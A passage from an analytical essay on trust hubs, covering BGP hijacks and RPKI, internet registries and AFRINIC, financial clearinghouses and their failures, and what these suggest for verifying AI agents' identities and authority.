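On 25 April 1997, a customer of the provider MAI Network Services sent it about 23,000 routes, most of which belonged to other networks. MAI had no filter to limit what that customer could announce, as Bono explained in *7007 Explanation and Apology* (1997). MAI's router, which used the number AS 7007, split the routes into smaller blocks and deleted their paths. This made MAI appear to be the origin of more than 73,000 routes, and other networks sent their traffic to it because the blocks were so specific.

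The trouble began at 11:30 a.m. MAI cut the router's connection to Sprint, its provider, at 11:45 and unplugged all its equipment at 12:15. Ten minutes later, Sprint called to say it could still see the routes, although the router that had announced them had no power. Some remained until about 7 p.m. Freedman (1997), in *7007*, reported that Sprint, UUNET and MCI all carried the false routes, and that the routes kept coming back after his own network cleared them. The protocol spread false routes as efficiently as correct ones, which is what Doyle and colleagues meant by a part that "fails on".

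The next famous case began in February 2008, when Pakistan's government ordered a block on YouTube. YouTube announced a route for 1,024 addresses, and all of its web servers were in one group of 256 of them. Pakistan Telecom announced a false route for those 256, apparently to stop traffic inside the country from reaching YouTube. But at 18:47 UTC on 24 February, the false route also reached the company's international provider, PCCW Global, which passed it on to the rest of the world.

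*The Day the YouTube Died* (Brown, Underwood and Zmijewski, 2008) reports that 97 networks were carrying the false route two and a half minutes later. *YouTube Hijacking*, an analysis by RIPE NCC, the regional registry that covers Europe, reports that YouTube took 80 minutes to respond. YouTube first announced the same 256 addresses, which won back some of the traffic, and then announced them as two blocks of 128. Many networks filter out blocks that small, so the blocks of 128 reached only 21 of RIPE NCC's observation points, while the block of 256 reached 105. The hijack ended at about 21:00, when PCCW withdrew the false route.

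YouTube depended on PCCW to stop the false route at its source, but PCCW's customer was Pakistan Telecom. An analysis on CircleID described the underlying problem as transitive trust, in which networks that trusted PCCW also ended up trusting whatever PCCW had accepted from others. Under bilateral agreements, the victim has no claim against a stranger's provider, and the provider best placed to stop a false route is paid by the network that sent it.

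Sometimes a network fails to check even its own neighbour. In July 2025, a user noticed that emails were being accepted but never arrived. According to *RPKI vs social engineering* (2026), by the Asia-Pacific registry APNIC, the cause was unauthorised networks announcing addresses that belonged to LACNIC, the registry for Latin America and the Caribbean. APNIC found that the attacker had taken over the identity of another company's network by sending a multinational transit provider a request on that company's letterhead, with a fake domain name, which the provider believed. The registries had to trace the route across two regions before the provider cut the attacker off.

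### Adding a hub

Five regional registries allocate internet addresses, each in its own part of the world, so they already knew who held which block. In 2011 they began to offer this information in a form that software can check, the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI). It works like this:

1. Each registry has a trust anchor, which plays the same part as a root key in a browser.
2. The registry issues a certificate to a network for the address blocks it holds.
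3. The network signs a record, called a Route Origin Authorisation, that states which AS may announce a block. The record can also allow that AS to announce smaller blocks within it, down to a set size.
4. Other networks download all the records and check the signatures back to the trust anchors.
5. They compare each route they receive with the records. A route is valid if a record covers its addresses and matches both its origin and its size. It is invalid if a record covers the addresses but none matches. If no record covers them, its status is "not found".
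6. Networks that use the system for filtering drop invalid routes but keep those with the status "not found".

The registries certify who may announce which addresses, but they do not choose routes. Each network decides whom to connect to, what to pay and whether to drop an invalid route. If a registry's service fails and its records expire, most of the affected routes become "not found" and traffic keeps flowing. The design therefore puts availability ahead of security, as browsers do when they cannot check whether a certificate is still valid.

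A June 2026 incident similar to Pakistan's shows how much the records can help. India ordered a block on the messaging service Telegram, and the carrier Rcom announced false routes that leaked abroad. Telegram had signed records for all its routes. *When Local Blocks Go Global* (Madory, 2026) found that one of the hijacked routes reached only 1.6% of the monitoring points used by Kentik, a network-analysis company, probably because other networks dropped it. Some users outside India still lost service because Rcom's only transit provider did not drop invalid routes.

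### A false route that passed the check

Two months later, an attacker got past the same defence to target Softaculous, whose Virtualizor software manages servers for hosting firms. Its update service used addresses belonging to the German provider Hetzner. On 28 August 2026 at 20:57 UTC, a false route for 256 of those addresses appeared through NexonHost, a Romanian network. It is not known whether NexonHost, one of its customers or an intruder sent it.

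The attacker had written Hetzner's number at the end of the path, as if NexonHost were passing on an announcement from Hetzner. Madory explains in *Latest BGP Hijack Targets Hosting Software Vendor* (2026) that the route counted as valid because its stated origin was correct and Hetzner's record for its block of 65,536 addresses also allowed blocks as small as 256. Hetzner was announcing only the large block, so no legitimate route of the same size competed with the false one.

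Virtualizor's *Security Incident* (2026) examined 368 observation points. While the hijack was active, typically about 72% of them sent this traffic towards the attacker. The route kept disappearing and returning, so the average over the whole 33 hours was about 28%.

The attacker also obtained a genuine certificate for the company's domains. Let's Encrypt checks from several distant locations before issuing a certificate, but the hijack was so widespread that enough of those checks reached the attacker's server. The certificate was in the public logs 33 minutes after the false route first appeared. Customers' servers that looked for updates during the hijack could then receive a malicious one without warning. Virtualizor believes only a handful of servers did, but it cannot produce a full list because the requests never reached its logs.

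Hetzner responded after almost 12 hours by announcing the 256 addresses itself, which ended the diversion within minutes. It withdrew this announcement shortly after 14:00 on 29 August. The attacker came back less than six hours later, and the second attack lasted about ten hours.

Ipregistry's *A 33-Hour BGP Hijack Passed RPKI, Fooled Let's Encrypt, and Shipped Malware* (2026) compares the safeguards that could have applied:

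| Safeguard | Effect on the false route | Status on 28 August |
|---|---|---|
| Origin record that also allows smaller blocks | Accepts it as valid | In use |
| Origin record for the large block only | Marks it invalid | Not in use, but in place by 3 September |
| Signed list of Hetzner's providers | Marks it invalid, because NexonHost is not on the list | Not published |
| Filter at NexonHost's transit provider | Rejects it before it spreads | Absent or bypassed |

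The third safeguard is the newer Autonomous System Provider Authorisation (ASPA), in which each network signs a list of its transit providers. It builds on the export rules that Gao and Rexford described. A legitimate path climbs from customers to providers, crosses at most one peering link and then descends from providers to customers. If a path descends to a customer and then climbs again, that customer has passed one provider's route to another provider, which the rules forbid.

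This kind of mistake is called a route leak, and checking origin records usually doesn't detect it because the origin is genuine. Even specialists make this mistake. *Route leak incident on January 22, 2026* (Herdes and Strickx, 2026) describes how a configuration error at Cloudflare leaked routes for 25 minutes and pulled other companies' traffic through its Miami data centre.

ASPA can also be evaded while few networks use it. Even if Hetzner had published its list, the attacker could have inserted the number of one of Hetzner's real providers between NexonHost's and Hetzner's. Unless that provider had also published a list, the check would have returned "unknown", and networks would have kept the route. They would have chosen it despite the longer path, because networks prefer a more specific block regardless of path length. Hetzner therefore needed the strict origin record as well. In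 early September 2026, only 2,543 networks, or 2.89%, had published a list, and fewer were checking them.

### Why adoption took over a decade

Origin records did not cover half of the routes for ordinary (IPv4) addresses until 2024, 13 years after the registries launched the system. Ipregistry reports that most large transit providers and exchange points now drop invalid routes.

The slow start makes sense because a network gains little from signing a record until others filter, or from filtering until others sign. Suppose 10% of networks have signed and 10% filter. The chance that a randomly chosen victim has a record and another randomly chosen network acts on it is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If both shares rise to 60%, the chance is 36%. This calculation ignores network size. A large carrier that drops a false route also protects the customers who rely on it, so progress was much faster once several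 of the largest carriers began filtering around 2020.

Networks also had little reason to go first. Brown and colleagues recommended in 2008 that providers filter their customers' announcements, but noted that this "only mostly helps everyone else". The provider pays for the work and risks blocking a paying customer by mistake. This is the same incentive problem as in the public goods game, but with tens of thousands of networks.

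Mutually Agreed Norms for Routing Security (MANRS), a voluntary programme that began in 2014, tries to change this through reputation. Network operators that join commit to preventing false announcements by their customers, keeping their contact details up to date and publishing the information that others need to check their routes. Roughly a thousand organisations have joined. But MANRS cannot fine anyone, and the operators that most need to improve have the least reason to join. MANRS had been asking operators to filter their customers' announcements for more than a decade when NexonHost's transit provider let the false route through.

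This suggests that safety checks for agents should be on by default in common software, or that large platforms should require them. If the choice is left to each principal, adoption of a check that mainly protects others could take years.

### The registries' new power

RPKI also made the registries more dangerous. Before RPKI, if a registry deleted a network's entry by mistake, the database was wrong but the network's traffic kept flowing. Now a change to the records can cause other networks to drop that network's routes.

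*On the Risk of Misbehaving RPKI Authorities* (Cooper, Heilman and colleagues, 2013) examined this risk for registries that make mistakes, are hacked or act under government pressure. It showed that an authority could sometimes take a chosen block of addresses offline. Suppose a provider has a record for a block of 65,536 addresses, and one of its customers has a separate record for 256 of them. If the customer's record disappears, the provider's record still covers those addresses and names a different origin. The customer's route therefore becomes invalid rather than "not found", and filtering networks drop it. The same thing can happen by accident when a record fails to download.

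Registries can come under legal pressure. In 2011, Dutch police ordered RIPE NCC, which is based in Amsterdam, to freeze the registration of four address blocks during an investigation into malicious software. The order covered entries in the registry's database, not routing records, but a court could try to apply an order to those too. A registry serves dozens of countries but has to obey the courts of the country where it is based.

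In January 2024, an intruder used a stolen password to enter Orange Spain's account at RIPE NCC, without breaking into the registry's own systems, and created records that made some of the company's routes invalid. Other networks correctly dropped those routes, and many of Orange's customers lost their connection for several hours. As more networks filter invalid routes, both the protection and the potential damage from a false record increase.

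### AFRINIC

A dispute can paralyse a hub without any technical failure, as happened at AFRINIC, the African registry, which is based in Mauritius. Between 2013 and 2016, AFRINIC allocated about 6.2 million addresses to a company called Cloud Innovation. It later accused the company of breaking the registry's terms, partly by using the addresses outside Africa, and tried to take them back. Cloud Innovation denied wrongdoing and sued.

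In July 2021, a Mauritian court froze up to $50 million in AFRINIC's bank accounts, and the registry struggled to pay its staff. By 2022, AFRINIC no longer had enough directors for a working board. The Supreme Court of Mauritius put it into receivership in September 2023 and instructed the receiver to organise elections. Members voted in June 2025, but the receiver annulled the election after a dispute over a proxy vote. Cloud Innovation then called for AFRINIC to be wound up. A second election in September 2025 produced a board of eight.

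AFRINIC's governance failed while its databases largely kept working, so a spare server would not have fixed the problem, and members had no rival registry to turn to. Whether this was also capture depends on which side one believes. AFRINIC's supporters saw a wealthy member using the courts to disable its regulator, while Cloud Innovation saw a regulator trying to seize property without good grounds. An outside appeals body that both sides accepted might have settled the dispute much faster, though it would have been one more hub to trust.

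The case also showed that there was no plan for replacing a failed registry. In 2025, the registries published draft rules that would let the others withdraw recognition from a registry and, in an emergency, have someone else run its services. It would have been much easier to agree on these rules before anyone needed them. A registry for agents should settle from the start who takes over its records and who can order the handover.

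### Direct terms and second-hand claims

Agents can probably settle commercial terms between themselves, much as networks do. A buyer's agent can agree on a price and delivery date with a seller's agent, see whether the goods arrive, and stop dealing with a seller who cheats. Such terms concern only the two parties, and each can observe most of what the other does.

Claims about third parties are harder to check. An agent may tell another that its principal has approved a purchase of up to $20,000, that a supplier has promised it stock, or that a third agent is reliable. The listener may know the speaker well and still be unable to check any of this, just as Sprint could not verify 73,000 routes by knowing MAI. The problem grows as agents subcontract work, because a false claim from one dishonest or broken agent can then pass through several honest ones.

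The fix in routing was to have the party concerned sign the claim, so that others could check it without trusting whoever passed it on. A principal could likewise sign a statement of what its agent may do, and a hub would vouch only for the principal's key. Packet Clearing House's peering agreements are bilateral but also rely on a hub, because they require partners to announce only addresses that a regional registry has delegated.

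The August 2026 hijack suggests two requirements for such statements. They should authorise no more than the agent currently needs, since Hetzner's permission for blocks it was not announcing helped only the attacker. They also need to be tied to a key that the agent uses to sign its own messages, because anyone can copy a true statement about someone else's authority. Hetzner's record correctly listed the network that could announce its addresses, but it could not prove that an announcement had come from that network.

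Agents may also need to be stricter than networks about missing records. Networks accept routes with no record because refusing them would cut off large parts of the internet, and a false route usually stops doing harm once it is removed. But a payment may be impossible to recover. YouTube's 80-minute response eventually brought its visitors back, but an agent could complete thousands of fraudulent purchases in that time. It would be reasonable to let agents make small purchases when a record is unavailable and require a new signed authorisation for large ones.

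## The record of financial clearing: moving bilateral risk into a hub

Unlike the regional internet registries, which vouch for addresses but pay nothing when a false route causes a loss, a financial clearinghouse guarantees trades between its members. If one member fails, the others should still receive what they were promised. Before 2008, banks held most of their privately traded derivatives as bilateral contracts. Governments have since pushed many of these contracts into clearinghouses, so we can compare the same market under both arrangements.

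A derivative is a contract whose payments depend on the price of something else. Suppose an airline and a bank agree on a fuel price of $100 a barrel for next June. If fuel then costs $130, the bank pays the airline $30 a barrel, and if it costs $80, the airline pays the bank $20. The airline is protected against high prices only if the bank can pay. Counterparty risk is the danger that the other side will fail before it pays. It lasts as long as the contract, which for some derivatives is decades.

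Two firms with several contracts between them usually agree to settle only the difference, which is called bilateral netting. If A owes B 100 on one contract and B owes A 30 on another, A pays B 70. But bilateral netting can't reduce debts that run in a circle, as when A owes B 100, B owes C 80, and C owes A 60.

| Firm | Owes | Others owe it | After netting through a clearinghouse |
|---|---|---|---|
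| A | 100 | 60 | Pays 40 |
| B | 80 | 100 | Receives 20 |
| C | 60 | 80 | Receives 20 |

The three debts add up to 240, but a clearinghouse can settle them all through multilateral netting, collecting 40 from A and paying 20 each to B and C. Netting also limits the damage if A fails, because the shortfall is only 40 and the clearinghouse has to cover it. Without the clearinghouse, B would be missing 100 and might then be unable to pay C.

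### How a clearinghouse guarantees a trade

1. **Novation.** Two members agree on a trade, and the clearinghouse replaces their contract with two new ones. It becomes the seller to the buyer and the buyer to the seller. Its gains on one contract match its losses on the other, so price changes don't affect it as long as both members pay.
2. **Initial margin.** Each member deposits collateral, meant to cover the losses that could build up between its last payment and the sale of its contracts.
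3. **Variation margin.** At least once a day, members whose contracts have lost value pay the clearinghouse, which passes the money to those whose contracts have gained.
4. **Default.** If a member fails to pay, the clearinghouse takes over its contracts, hedges them against further price changes and auctions them to other members.
5. **Loss absorption.** Any loss falls first on the defaulter's margin and its contribution to a common default fund, then on a slice of the clearinghouse's own capital, and then on the other members' contributions to the fund.

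Suppose a defaulter has deposited 50 in margin and 5 in the fund, and the clearinghouse has put up 3 of its own capital. If the auction leaves a loss of 70, these cover 58 and the other members pay the remaining 12. The clearinghouse's share is small, but it is used before the other members pay anything, which gives the clearinghouse's owners a reason to require enough margin.

Margin is by far the largest layer. British clearinghouses held about £145 billion in initial margin and £10 billion in default funds at the end of 2017, according to *Central Clearing and Resolution*, a speech by Cunliffe (2018), then a deputy governor of the Bank of England.

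### When a partial hub increases the risk

A clearinghouse usually handles only some types of derivative. Duffie and Zhu (2011) showed in an influential model that moving just part of a market into a hub can increase how much its members stand to lose.

Their model has N dealers, and every pair trades K classes of derivative. The amount one dealer will owe another in each class is random, equally likely to run in either direction, and independent of all the others. Its typical size is the same in every class. A dealer's exposure to a partner is whatever the partner owes it after netting, or zero if the dealer owes the partner. Let the average exposure from one class with one partner be 1.

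Independent amounts partly cancel, so a pair that nets K classes has an average exposure of √K, not K. With N − 1 partners, a dealer's total exposure without a clearinghouse is

(N − 1)√K.

If one class moves to a clearinghouse, the dealer nets the other K − 1 classes with each partner, and nets the cleared class across all its partners at once. Its exposure becomes

(N − 1)√(K − 1) + √(N − 1).

This is lower than before only if

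K < N²/(4(N − 1)).

The limit is about 3.3 classes for 12 dealers and about 7.8 for 30. With six classes, clearing one of them therefore raises each dealer's exposure from 26.9 to 27.9 when there are 12 dealers, but lowers it from 71.0 to 70.2 when there are 30.

Moving one of six classes to a clearinghouse can raise a dealer's total exposure, because that class had been cancelling some of what each pair of dealers owed on the other five. A pair's exposure is 2.45 when it nets six classes and 2.24 when it nets five, so the move reduces a dealer's exposure to each partner by only 0.21. For a dealer with 11 partners, this removes about 2.3 in total and adds 3.3 at the clearinghouse. With 29 partners, it removes 6.2 and adds 5.4.

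The same formula shows the effect of adding more clearinghouses.

| Arrangement, with six classes | Exposure per dealer, 12 dealers | 30 dealers |
|---|---|---|
| No clearinghouse | 26.9 | 71.0 |
| One class cleared | 27.9 | 70.2 |
| Two classes, each in its own clearinghouse | 28.6 | 68.8 |
| Two classes in one clearinghouse | 26.7 | 65.6 |
| All six, each in its own clearinghouse | 19.9 | 32.3 |
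| All six in one clearinghouse | 8.1 | 13.2 |

Exposure is by far the lowest when a single clearinghouse handles every class of contract. Clearing only some contracts can be worse than clearing none, especially if each class has its own clearinghouse.

### Different assumptions

Classes of derivative differ in size and risk, and their prices are often correlated. Cont and Kokholm (2013), in *Central Clearing of OTC Derivatives*, found that this greatly affects how many members a clearinghouse needs to reduce exposure. When Duffie and Zhu used the actual sizes of six classes but assumed they were independent and equally risky per dollar, a clearinghouse for one class needed at least 461 members, far more than any could expect to have. If the cleared class is three times as risky per dollar as the rest, it needs only 54. If the classes also have a correlation of 0.1 with one another, it needs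 17.

Both changes make the offsets within a pair less valuable. Five small risks cannot cancel much of one large one, and debts that tend to run in the same direction do not cancel, so a pair loses less by moving the risky class elsewhere.

Cont and Kokholm then simulated 20 dealers, ten with the reported positions of the largest US dealers and ten imaginary European dealers modeled on them. They compared clearinghouses for interest rate swaps, in which two parties exchange fixed for variable interest payments, and credit default swaps, which pay out if a borrower defaults. Clearing most interest rate swaps cut total expected exposure by 26%, while clearing only credit default swaps raised it by 2%. Clearing both types cut exposure by 36% with two separate clearinghouses and by 44% with a single one. These figures assume no correlation between the two types, and a small correlation improved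 them slightly.

Not every dealer gained. State Street, which held few swaps, had about 1% more exposure in most of these arrangements. *Does central clearing reduce counterparty risk in realistic financial networks?* (2015) finds that a clearinghouse always worsens netting on average in a large scale-free network, where the market depends on a few key dealers. Most members have few partners, so they have little to net at the hub. In Duffie and Zhu's model, a dealer needs at least 22 partners to benefit from clearing one class out of six.

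All this work on netting concerns how much parties owe one another, which is only part of the risk. Cont and Kokholm note that their method understates the benefit of clearing because it treats a dollar owed by a clearinghouse as no safer than one owed by a dealer. But they also warn that a single clearinghouse for everything would concentrate risk, and that a model of average exposures cannot measure that danger.

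### Lehman Brothers

The American bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September 2008 with contracts of both kinds. Its British subsidiary had 66,390 interest rate swaps at the London clearinghouse LCH, with a notional value of $9 trillion. (Notional value is the sum on which interest is calculated, and is far larger than the amount anyone could lose.)

Eight days later, LCH.Clearnet (2008) announced that its exposure had fallen by more than 90% and that it did not expect to need its default fund. Its members had to help hedge the portfolio, and LCH.Clearnet then auctioned the contracts among them, closing out the whole portfolio by 8 October. The process used about a third of Lehman's margin, according to the Bank for International Settlements' *Two defaults at CCPs, 10 years apart* (2018), and neither the clearinghouse nor its members lost anything.

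Firms with uncleared contracts claimed $51 billion from Lehman and waited four years for the first payments, according to Cunliffe. Other clearinghouses also dealt with Lehman's contracts within weeks. Only one, in Hong Kong, ran out of Lehman's collateral, and it lost about $20 million.

This is impressive, but comparing three weeks with four years is not entirely fair. Clearinghouses accept only contracts with standard terms, reliable prices and enough potential buyers, which are easier to close out anywhere. Lehman's uncleared partners also often held little or no collateral. Some of the difference came from holding deposits, which two parties can arrange without a hub, although finding buyers for 66,390 contracts during a panic is much harder without one.

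### One trader in Norway

A far smaller default caused more trouble ten years later. Einar Aas, a Norwegian trader, had bet through Nasdaq Clearing in Sweden that German and Nordic electricity prices would move closer together. On 10 September 2018 the prices moved sharply apart, and he could not pay a margin call in full. Nasdaq declared him in default the next morning and auctioned his contracts among four other members. The loss exceeded his collateral by €114 million.

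Nasdaq's own capital covered the first €7 million. The other €107 million came from the members' fund for commodities, which held €166 million, so one trader's default used up almost two thirds of it. FIA, a trade body for the derivatives industry, reports that the members had refilled the fund by 17 September.

Reuters' *High stakes* (2018) found that the fund had held just €74 million that March, so the same loss then would have left it €33 million short. Nasdaq would have had to draw on the additional capital and general fund behind it.

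BIS describes two weaknesses in how Nasdaq set Aas's margin. First, Nasdaq gave him a 50% discount on the combined margin for the two halves of his bet because it assumed that German and Nordic prices would keep moving together. If they move in opposite directions, a trader can lose on both halves. Second, Nasdaq required no extra margin for his large share of a shrinking market, where his contracts would be hard to sell. BIS notes a suggestion that clearinghouses sometimes keep margins low to compete for business. If so, competition between hubs can make them less safe as well as more responsive.

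Sweden's financial regulator, Finansinspektionen, later fined Nasdaq Clearing 300 million kronor, which an appeal court cut to 250 million. The regulator's *Nasdaq Clearing Aktiebolag receives a warning and an administrative fine* cites insufficient margin calls among serious deficiencies. But the regulator clarified that it had not established whether an error in Nasdaq's margin calculation caused the 2018 losses.

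### Three clearinghouses that failed

Only three clearinghouses failed in the 50 years before 2018, according to BIS's *CCP failures* (2018). All three failed after unusually large price swings, when members could not meet their margin calls.

The world price of sugar rose sixfold between 1973 and 1974 and then collapsed, bringing down the Caisse de Liquidation, the Paris exchange's only clearinghouse. In *The Failure of a Clearinghouse*, Bignon and Vuillemey used archives to explain why. They blame a weak pool of investors and the clearinghouse's failure to stop one member's position from growing too large. They also found that the clearinghouse delayed closing out that position because its interests had become aligned with the defaulting member's.

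Suppose a clearinghouse has capital of 10, and closing out a failed member's positions now would leave a loss of 30 beyond the member's margin. If the clearinghouse waits, there is an even chance that prices recover and nobody loses anything, and an even chance that the loss grows to 80.

| | Expected loss to the owners | Expected loss to everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close out now | 10 | 20 | 30 |
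| Wait | 5 | 35 | 40 |

Waiting is worse overall but better for the owners, who cannot lose more than their 10. The future fees that kept a hub honest in the earlier bribery model still give a healthy clearinghouse a reason to be strict. But a clearinghouse close to failure can expect few future fees, so this incentive is weakest when members most need it to be strict.

The Kuala Lumpur Commodity Clearing House failed in 1983 according to BIS, or in 1984 according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Examining the Causes of Historical Failures of Central Counterparties* (2021). The OTC Space's *History of Central Counterparty Failures and Near-Failures, Derivative Primer 7* describes how six large brokers defaulted after palm oil prices crashed. The clearinghouse had not raised margins as prices became more volatile, and the exchange did not use its power to suspend trading. Slow registration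 of trades then made it hard to work out who owed what to whom.

In Hong Kong, the exchange, the clearinghouse that monitored positions and the company that guaranteed trades were separate bodies. The stock exchange closed for four days during the crash of October 1987, and defaults overwhelmed the guarantor. The government led a rescue, which Cox's *Central counterparties in crisis* calls the only known successful resolution of a clearinghouse. Splitting a hub's powers can make bribery harder, but here it meant that those best placed to notice a dangerous position would not bear the loss, and so lacked the incentive to act.

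Three failures in half a century is a good record, but it is weak evidence about the danger today, because those clearinghouses served single commodity or futures markets and the largest now serve banks around the world.

### The cancelled nickel trades

On 8 March 2022, soon after Russia invaded Ukraine, the price of nickel on the London Metal Exchange (LME) rose from about $48,000 a tonne to more than $100,000 within hours. Firms that had bet on a fall, including the Chinese producer Tsingshan, faced huge losses. At the new price, the exchange's clearinghouse, LME Clear, would have had to demand almost $20 billion in margin, and the LME feared that several members would default. It halted trading that morning and cancelled all nickel trades made since midnight, worth about $12 billion.

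Those who had sold at the high prices lost their profits. Two of them, the hedge fund Elliott and the trading firm Jane Street, sued for about $456 million and $15 million respectively. The LME and LME Clear belong to the same company, Hong Kong Exchanges and Clearing, and a wave of defaults could have cost LME Clear its own capital. So the LME had a financial interest in the outcome when it decided whether the trades would stand.

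The High Court in London ruled for the LME in November 2023, and the Court of Appeal agreed in October 2024. The judges found that the LME's rules allowed it to cancel the trades and that its decision was not irrational. They ruled on whether the decision was lawful, not on whether an arbiter with nothing at stake would have made the same one.

In March 2025, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority fined the London Metal Exchange (LME) £9.2 million for inadequate controls. Only relatively junior staff had been on duty for much of the night, and they had suspended automatic limits on price changes without alerting senior managers. An earlier halt would have left far fewer trades to cancel.

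The case does not prove that the LME was captured. Cancelling the trades may well have prevented a chain of defaults that would have hurt most members, including some who lost money when the trades were cancelled. But an honest hub and a captured one could both have made this choice, so those who lost money had good reason to want an independent decision. The LME could have arranged in advance for an outside panel to rule on any cancellation that affected its own group's money.

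### Mandatory hubs

In 2009, G20 leaders agreed that standardised derivatives traded privately between firms should go through clearinghouses. The United States put this into law in 2010 and the European Union in 2012. Regulators also required more collateral for many of the contracts that stayed bilateral. Cunliffe reports that by 2017, collateral covered nearly two thirds of global banks' exposures on privately traded derivatives, up from about a third a decade earlier.

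Firms had not moved everything to clearinghouses voluntarily, and the netting models suggest that one reason is that members with few partners may gain little. Post-crisis rules impose higher charges on uncleared contracts, but a paper from the US Treasury's Office of Financial Research, summarised in Finadium's *OFR white paper*, found that clearing is still not necessarily cheaper.

The result is a heavily concentrated system. Carney (2017) said in *A Fine Balance*, a speech he gave as governor of the Bank of England, that LCH handled more than 90% of the world's cleared interest rate swaps. LCH still dominates that market. Since Britain left, the European Union has been uneasy about relying so heavily on a hub outside its jurisdiction. Since 2025, it has required some large firms to keep active accounts at clearinghouses inside the EU, but it has extended their permission to use British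 ones until June 2028 because cutting off LCH abruptly would be very disruptive.

Having several clearinghouses offers less protection than it would if they were independent of one another. They share many of the same large banks as members, and Cunliffe notes that these banks also supply clearinghouses with credit, custody and settlement services. The failure of one such bank could therefore strain several clearinghouses at once.

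A mandate also makes it harder for banks to discipline a clearinghouse by leaving, so regulators have to discipline it instead. A bank that dislikes its clearinghouse's rules can no longer go back to bilateral contracts for the trades it has to clear, and it may have no other clearinghouse to use.

### When the money runs out

Large clearinghouses are supposed to hold enough money to survive the failure of their two largest members in extreme but plausible conditions. If that is not enough, the rulebook allows the clearinghouse first to demand more cash from the surviving members, then to reduce what it pays to those whose contracts have gained value. If it owes them 100 and has 80, for example, each gets 80% of its gain. As a last resort, it can cancel some or all of its contracts, known as a tear-up.

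Members agree to this sequence when they join, so a clearinghouse can shrink its debts without going bankrupt. But a tear-up would leave firms without the protection they had bought, during a crisis. Cunliffe argues that a public authority should therefore be able to take over before the sequence ends. It might, for example, cancel a few contracts early to stop losses from spreading. If it departs from the rulebook, members should be compensated for any losses beyond those they would have had under the rulebook.

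The EU adopted a similar law in 2021, which also requires clearinghouses to commit a second portion of their own capital. Britain gave the Bank of England wider powers in 2023. No major clearinghouse has failed since, so these powers remain untested.

Most of these defences apply only when a member defaults. If a clearinghouse suffers a cyberattack or loses money on its investments, it generally has to cover the loss with its own capital, not its members' money, and it can go bankrupt if that capital runs out.

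### The US Treasury market

The market for US government bonds, known as Treasuries, is the next large one to move to central clearing. In December 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted rules under which clearinghouses for Treasuries must require their direct members to clear eligible trades. The deadline is 31 December 2026 for ordinary purchases and sales, and 30 June 2027 for repos, in which one party sells bonds and promises to buy them back. Both dates are a year later than originally planned.

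The mandate already has exceptions. The SEC exempted certain repos with foreign parties and between related companies on 30 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Narrows Treasury Clearing Scope for Some Foreign and Affiliate Repos* (2026). *The SEC Opened a Repo Clearing Exit* (Gayed, 2026) reports that the foreign exemption has a 25% cap, which will fall to 10% after June 2030.

The SEC lists three authorised clearing agencies for Treasuries: the Fixed Income Clearing Corporation, which has long dominated the market, and newer agencies owned by CME and ICE. CME planned to open its agency on 7 December 2026, subject to regulatory approvals. More choice should help members who dislike one hub's terms, but splitting trades between clearinghouses reduces netting in Duffie and Zhu's model.

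Clearinghouse members are still arguing about who should pay for failures. In September 2026, the SEC delayed a decision on one Treasury clearinghouse's plan for a new fund to deal with members' bankruptcies. Smaller brokers complained that they would have to pay for the largest members' risks, according to Law360's *Treasury Clearinghouse's Stress Fund Delayed By SEC Review*.

### What a guarantee for agents would need

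In Ng and Shen's simulated market, a mediator protected agents by carrying out both sides of a trade at once, so it never had to pay for anyone's default. An escrow service can do the same for a simple purchase. A guarantee becomes useful when delivery comes later. Suppose an agent reserves 1,000 hours of computing for next month at $2 an hour, and the seller then disappears. If the price has risen to $3, a replacement costs an extra $1,000, which a hub that guaranteed the deal has to pay.

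The hub should cover most of the losses from a seller's default with collateral that the seller has already deposited. To set the amount, the hub must estimate how far prices could move before it finds a replacement seller. Nasdaq's experience suggests that it should be cautious about requiring less collateral just because risks have offset each other in the past. The hub also has to add up positions by principal, because a thousand agents that each stay within a modest limit can still create a very large position if they all belong to the same company.

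The hub also needs to charge riskier members more. Suppose half its members are careful, with an expected loss of $10 each, and half are careless, with an expected loss of $100 each. A flat fee of $55 covers the expected losses, but the careful members overpay by $45 and have a reason to leave. If they do, the fee has to rise to $100 to cover the careless members who remain.

A hub for AI agents may need to plan for more than the failure of its two largest members, because many principals may rely on the same model. It should also estimate how much it would lose if every agent running on its most widely used model failed at once.

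Many agent deals would not suit a guarantee. The hub needs a market price to calculate the margin, and other sellers to replace a party that fails. Computing hours have both, but a custom contract in ordinary language may have neither. Netting may not help much either. Banks buy and sell the same contracts all day, but a shopper's agent only buys, so few of its debts could cancel out.

Before it opens, the hub should also set rules for what happens if its own money runs out, including which deals it will cancel, at what price, and who decides if the hub stands to gain. The rules should address an attack on the hub itself, because a fund reserved for members' defaults would not cover the losses. LCH had three weeks and the help of experienced traders to deal with Lehman's contracts, but agents that trade around the clock could make thousands of new deals in the time it takes someone to read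 the rules.

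## The trust infrastructure now being built for AI agents

A hub has to know who an agent's principal is before it can demand collateral from them. Most of the infrastructure that companies and researchers have built for AI agents so far is for identifying principals and helping agents find each other. Card networks have begun to handle agents' purchases, but very little of the infrastructure yet checks how agents behave.

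Agents already have common ways to communicate. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic created, connects models to tools and data. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets agents from different organisations pass tasks to each other. Neither protocol establishes who an agent is or whether others should trust it.

The Agent Name Service (ANS) is a detailed design for filling that gap. *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company's payment agent that is instructed to wire $50,000 to a supplier's invoicing agent. A fraudster could register a similar-looking domain, get a valid web certificate for it and pose as the supplier. Or the real supplier could pass a security audit and then quietly replace the model behind its agent, while its certificate stayed valid.

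### Registering and checking an agent

ANS gives each agent a name that combines a version number with an internet domain, such as ans://v1.5.0.support.example.com. Registration works as follows:

1. The agent's host generates its keys and sends a request to a registration authority. The request includes the domain, the version and at least one address where others can reach the agent.
2. The authority checks that the applicant controls the domain, with the same kind of test that web certificate authorities use.
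3. The authority obtains two certificates. A public certificate authority vouches for the domain, and a private one vouches for the full name, including the version. (Industry rules forbid public authorities from putting such names in website certificates.)
4. The authority signs a record of the registration and adds it to a transparency log, which works much like the logs of web certificates.
5. The host receives the certificates and publishes several records in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's address book. One contains a fingerprint of the web certificate, and another points to the log entry.

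Suppose both agents in the $50,000 example have registered. When the payment agent connects, the supplier's agent presents its web certificate. The payment agent presents its identity certificate, and the supplier's agent checks it against the private authority's root. The payment agent then compares the supplier's certificate with the fingerprint in DNS and checks the log to see whether the supplier's agent's registration is genuine and still active.

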